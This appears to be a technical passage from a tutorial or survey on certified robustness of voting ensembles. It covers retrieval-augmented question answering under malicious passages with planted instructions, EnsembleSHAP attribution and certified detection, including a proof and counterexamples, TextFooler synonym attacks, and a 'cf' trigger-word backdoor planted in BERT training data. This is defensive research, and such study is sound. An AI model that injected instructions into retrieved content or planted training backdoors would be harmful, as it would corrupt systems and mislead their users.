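With ten passages in separate groups, Mistral-7B answered 81 percent of 100 multiple-choice news questions correctly without an attack, and 71 percent were certified against one malicious passage. When the model wrote short answers to such questions, keyword voting was right on 71 percent without an attack and certified 38 percent. The certified share is lower for short answers partly because every combination of undecided keywords has to lead to the right answer. Real attacks did less damage than the certificate allows for. Keyword voting still got 72 percent of the short answers right when the malicious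 passage contained planted instructions.

The budget of one passage in ten assumes that an attacker rarely controls more than a few of the top search results. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search, where the search engine is trusted. But a single false press release may appear on six of the ten pages, and it would count as six malicious passages under the certificate. Grouping the passages by original source would help if the defender could identify that source.

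## Finding the perturbed features after the label has flipped

An attacker who perturbs more features than the certified radius covers may flip the label. The two counts can then help find the features responsible. In the 12-feature example, at least 83 votes must change to flip the label, and every changed vote comes from a group with a perturbed feature. After a flip from A to B, the perturbed features therefore tend to belong to unusually many groups that vote B.

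Wang and Jia's EnsembleSHAP is a feature attribution method designed for the all-subsets ensemble. It scores each feature by its contribution to the predicted label.

### A score made of votes

The score of feature i for label c is the share of all groups that contain i and vote for c, divided by the group size k:

$$\alpha_i^c = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{|\{\,j : i \in S_j \text{ and group } j \text{ votes } c\,\}|}{G}.$$

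The scoring splits each vote equally among the k features in its group, so the scores for a label c add up to c's vote share. A feature belongs to a fraction k/d of the groups, so its score for c cannot exceed 1/d. It reaches 1/d when every group that contains the feature votes for c.

The Shapley value, a better-known attribution method from game theory, measures how much the output changes on average when a feature is added to a random set of other features. Computing it for an ensemble would mean collecting new votes for each of many feature sets. Wang and Jia prove that their score ranks the features in the same order as the Shapley values of the ensemble's vote share, if all labels are treated as tied when fewer than k features are present. Their score uses only the votes already collected, and computing it took 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text.

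In a random sample of groups, some features appear more often than others by chance. The program corrects for this by taking the share of each feature's sampled groups that vote for c and dividing it by d, which estimates the same score.

### The two perturbed features in the example

Take again the attack on features 4 and 5 after which all 100 exposed groups vote B and B wins by 122 votes to 98. The table shows how many groups contain each feature and vote B:

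| Feature | Groups voting B before the attack | Groups voting B after the attack | Score for B after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 3 each | 55 each | 0.083 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 19 each | 34 each | 0.052 |
| 6 to 12 | 3 each | 22 each | 0.033 |

The defender has only the last two columns, but they are enough to identify the perturbed features, 4 and 5, which have the highest possible score, 1/12. Features 1 to 3 come next because many of their groups voted B from the start. Each untouched feature also shares 19 groups with feature 4 or 5, which raises its score.

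An attacker might try to be less conspicuous by changing only as many votes as necessary. B needs 111 votes to win and gets 22 from unexposed groups, so at least 89 of the 100 exposed groups must vote B. At most 11 can vote A, which means features 4 and 5 each belong to at least 44 groups that vote B. No unperturbed feature belongs to more than 34. The same holds for every other pair that can flip this label, so the two perturbed features always have the two highest scores.

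### Attacks that leave the explanation unchanged

For most attribution methods, an attacker can flip the label and hide the cause, so the analyst sees the wrong label with an explanation that looks normal. In *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger call this an explanation-preserving attack.

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tried such attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that classified more than 91 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The explanations were heat maps from GradCAM, a popular method that uses a network's internal activations and gradients. The attacker could change every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy fell to zero, while the heat maps changed by a mean squared difference of only 0.001, compared with about 0.34 when the attacker tried to change them as much as possible. Training on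 adversarial examples helped, but the defences tested lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5 to 22 percentage points.

These results show why a guarantee would be valuable, but not how EnsembleSHAP would perform, because they concern a different attacker and a different kind of explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger think the most pressing open question is which guarantees are possible for explanations of existing models.

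### Certified detection

Wang and Jia give a guarantee for feature-group ensembles called the certified detection size. Suppose an attack perturbs at most b features and flips the label, and the defender then lists the e features with the highest scores for the predicted label. The certified detection size is the largest r for which Wang and Jia can prove that the list contains at least r of the perturbed features, whichever such attack was used.

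The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose fewer than r perturbed features are on the list. Then at least b − r + 1 perturbed features are missing from it, and at least e − r + 1 untouched features are on it. None of the missing perturbed features scores higher than any of these untouched ones.
2. The new label must have gained votes equal to at least half the gap. Each gained vote comes from an exposed group, so the scores of the perturbed features for the new label must rise in total.
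3. The r − 1 perturbed features that may be on the list can each account for a rise of at most 1/d. The missing ones must account for the rest, and at least one of them scores no less than their average.
4. An untouched feature's score can rise only through the groups it shares with perturbed features, and the number of these groups has a known limit.
5. If the average in step 3 is above the highest score that step 4 allows, some missing perturbed feature outranks an untouched feature on the list, which contradicts step 1.

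Write g for the gap in vote shares before the attack. Let L be the sum of the b − r + 1 lowest scores for the rival label before the attack, and U the score in place e − r + 1 from the top. The condition, which must hold for every rival, is

$$\frac{1}{b-r+1}\left[\frac{g}{2k}-\frac{r-1}{d}+L\right] \ge U+\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\binom{d-1}{k-1}-\binom{d-1-b}{k-1}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

In the 12-feature example with b = 2, counting scores in groups, half the gap is 82 votes, and the two lowest features belong to three B groups each. The scores of the two perturbed features must therefore total at least 88, an average of 44. An untouched feature starts with at most 19 and shares 19 groups with the perturbed ones, so it reaches at most 38, and the feature with the highest score must be a perturbed one.

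To guarantee that both are on the list, the proof allows for one of them rising by 55, which leaves at least 82 − 55 + 3 = 30 for the other. Features 1 to 3 might reach 38, but the rest can reach only 22, so both perturbed features must be among the top five. This guarantee is weaker than the direct count above, which placed them in the top two, because the theorem uses only the gap and the scores, not the full list of votes.

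Wang and Jia give an alternative condition that considers the untouched features together. An exposed group contains at most k − 1 untouched features, which limits the total rise in their scores. This condition can help only when the list is long compared with the number of perturbed features times the group size.

A larger budget makes detection harder in two ways. The required rise is spread over more perturbed features, so each can have a lower score, and untouched features share more groups with perturbed ones. Small groups make detection easier. With k = 1, for example, an untouched feature shares no group with a perturbed one, so its score cannot rise.

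### When the new label wins without gaining votes

Step 2 of the proof gives the correct number of new votes when there are two labels, but with a third label, B can win without gaining any votes. This case makes the theorem false as stated, and Wang and Jia do not treat it separately in their appendix.

A small counterexample has 12 features, groups of three and three labels. The 220 possible groups can be split into 55 sets of four disjoint groups, so that each feature appears once in every set. Suppose all the groups in 28 of the sets vote A, those in 22 vote B and those in the other 5 vote C. A wins with 112 votes, against 88 for B and 20 for C. Every feature belongs to 28 groups that vote A, 22 that vote B and 5 that vote C.

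The theorem's guarantee can fail when the attacker perturbs feature 1. The condition for B holds because 12 + 22 = 34 exceeds 22 + 10 = 32, so the theorem certifies that feature 1 will have the highest score after any flip to B. (The condition also holds for C.) But suppose the 28 groups that contain feature 1 and voted A all switch to C. A drops to 84 votes, C rises to 48, and B wins with the 88 it already had. Each of the 12 features still belongs to 22 groups voting B, so their scores for B are tied and can't identify feature 1. If three more of feature 1's groups switch from B to C, B still wins by 85 to 84, and no feature has a lower score than feature 1.

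The attack leaves a trace in the votes for A. None of the groups containing feature 1 still votes for A, while each other feature belongs to about 23 groups that do. A defender could look for this by comparing scores across labels, but would have to guess which label the input had before the attack.

Step 2 has a smaller problem that the paper also doesn't address, and it too can occur with only two labels. An exposed group may switch away from the new label, and if it contains two perturbed features, both of their scores fall. Suppose the ten groups that contain both features 4 and 5 vote B, the 90 that contain only one of them vote A, and 21 of the other 120 vote B. A leads by 189 to 31. If every exposed vote switches, B wins by 111 to 109. According to the proof, features 4 and 5 must together gain at least 79 appearances in groups that vote B, but they gain only 70.

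The two perturbed features still have the highest scores in this case. However, with 100 features in groups of 20, there is a two-label example in which the theorem certifies that a perturbed feature comes first, but an untouched one actually does. Each of the two perturbed features belongs to a B-voting group 16.2 percent of the time, and the untouched one 16.5 percent. The example requires a contrived base classifier, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for any base classifier.

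Both problems can be fixed, but the guarantee becomes weaker. For two labels, leaving L out of the condition is enough. In the original 12-feature example, the results for the top one and the top five both still hold after this change. For more labels, the defender must also replace half the gap with the gap minus the exposed share, because A cannot lose more votes than there are exposed groups. In the three-label counterexample, the gap is 24 votes and one feature exposes 55 groups, so nothing can be certified.

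### Finding altered words

Wang and Jia tested the score on 200 test texts from each of three collections. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews and IMDb contains whole reviews, both labeled positive or negative. AG News contains news items in four categories. For the base classifier, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on masked text. The ensemble took a vote over 1,000 random groups, each with a fifth of the words.

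The test-time attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the label changes. It ran without its check that the new sentence resembles the old one, which makes the attack stronger. It flipped 92 percent of the labels on SST-2, 56 percent on IMDb and 87.5 percent on AG News.

They also tried a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants the meaningless word "cf" in a tenth of the training texts so that the model learns to associate it with one label. Inserting "cf" three times into a test text produced the attacker's label at least 92 percent of the time. The certificate covers only test-time attacks, but the defender can still compute the scores.

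The table shows what share of the altered or inserted words were among the ten with the highest scores, in texts where the attack had succeeded. For comparison, Wang and Jia computed Shapley values for the base classifier on its own:

| | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced per text, on average | 2.5 | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Replaced words found, EnsembleSHAP | 84.2% | 29.4% | 52.9% |
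| Replaced words found, Shapley values | 86.4% | 24.3% | 52.3% |
| Inserted "cf" found, EnsembleSHAP | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Inserted "cf" found, Shapley values | 98.7% | 60.8% | 93.6% |

The score finds planted words very reliably. It beats Shapley values by a large margin only for the backdoor on IMDb, and it does slightly worse than they do for replaced words on SST-2. An SST-2 sentence has about 21 words, so ten words picked at random would include almost half of the replaced ones. A shorter list is a better test there, and the top five words still included 97.5 percent of the inserted "cf"s. On IMDb, the attack typically replaced 14 words, so a list of ten can't include them all. About a third of the ten were replaced words.

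The scores are better at finding words that support the new label. When Wang and Jia deleted the highest-scoring tenth of the words from attacked IMDb reviews, the predicted label changed in 98 percent of cases, compared with 84.5 percent when they used Shapley values. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the new label probably leads by so little that deleting some of the words that support it is enough to change the prediction. Some of that support comes from words the attacker did not change.

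### Certified detection rates

The certified detection rate is the certified detection size divided by the budget b. Wang and Jia computed it from 10,000 sampled groups per input at 99 percent confidence. On all three text collections, the rate rose when the list was longer and fell when the attacker could alter more words. Sampling more groups or masking more words also raised it.

They also certified pictures, treating each square patch of 14 by 14 pixels as one feature and listing the top 5 percent of patches. Each group kept 5 percent of the patches. ImageNette and ImageNet-100 are subsets of ImageNet with 10 and 100 labels:

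| Altered patches | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% | 86% |
| 3 | 77% | 89% | 74% |
| 5 | 64% | 84% | 63% |

These three collections and AG News have more than two labels, so the problem with votes for a third label affects their rates. In practice, the scores may well be enough to find that many patches, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Only the smaller problem affects the rates for SST-2 and IMDb.

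The rates are also averages over the test set, and the condition is easiest to meet for inputs with a large gap. Many of those inputs have labels that cannot flip within the budget. One altered patch can affect 5 percent of the groups, so it cannot flip the label of a picture whose winning label leads by more than 10 percentage points. A guarantee of finding the patch after a flip adds nothing for such a picture. A rate over only the inputs whose labels are not certified would better measure how well detection works where it is needed.

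### What the scores cannot reveal

A defender cannot use the scores to detect an attack. Every input has highest-scoring features, and in an unaltered review these are the words that most support its label. An altered input could also occur naturally, and it would produce the same votes and scores.

Detecting attacks is a separate problem. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow et al., 2022) describes a detector that checks how consistent a model's internal activations are across random subspaces. It ranked a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one 92 to 98 percent of the time. The detector needs only clean examples for calibration, but its performance was measured on particular attacks and is not guaranteed.

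Deleting the highest-scoring words from every input as a precaution would change the labels of many unaltered texts. Removing the top-scoring fifth of the words changed the label for 60.5 percent of unaltered SST-2 sentences and 74.5 percent of unaltered IMDb reviews.

Unlike the certified radius, the certified detection size depends on the votes before the attack, so a defender who receives only the altered input cannot compute it. The detection size is useful for evaluating an ensemble on clean test data, but an analyst cannot use it to determine how many of the listed words in a suspicious email are false.

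The groups must also overlap for the score to distinguish individual features. With disjoint groups, all the features in a group have the same score because they share a single vote. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's MNIST ensemble with 60 groups, the votes could at best narrow the search for one altered pixel to the 13 or 14 pixels in its group.
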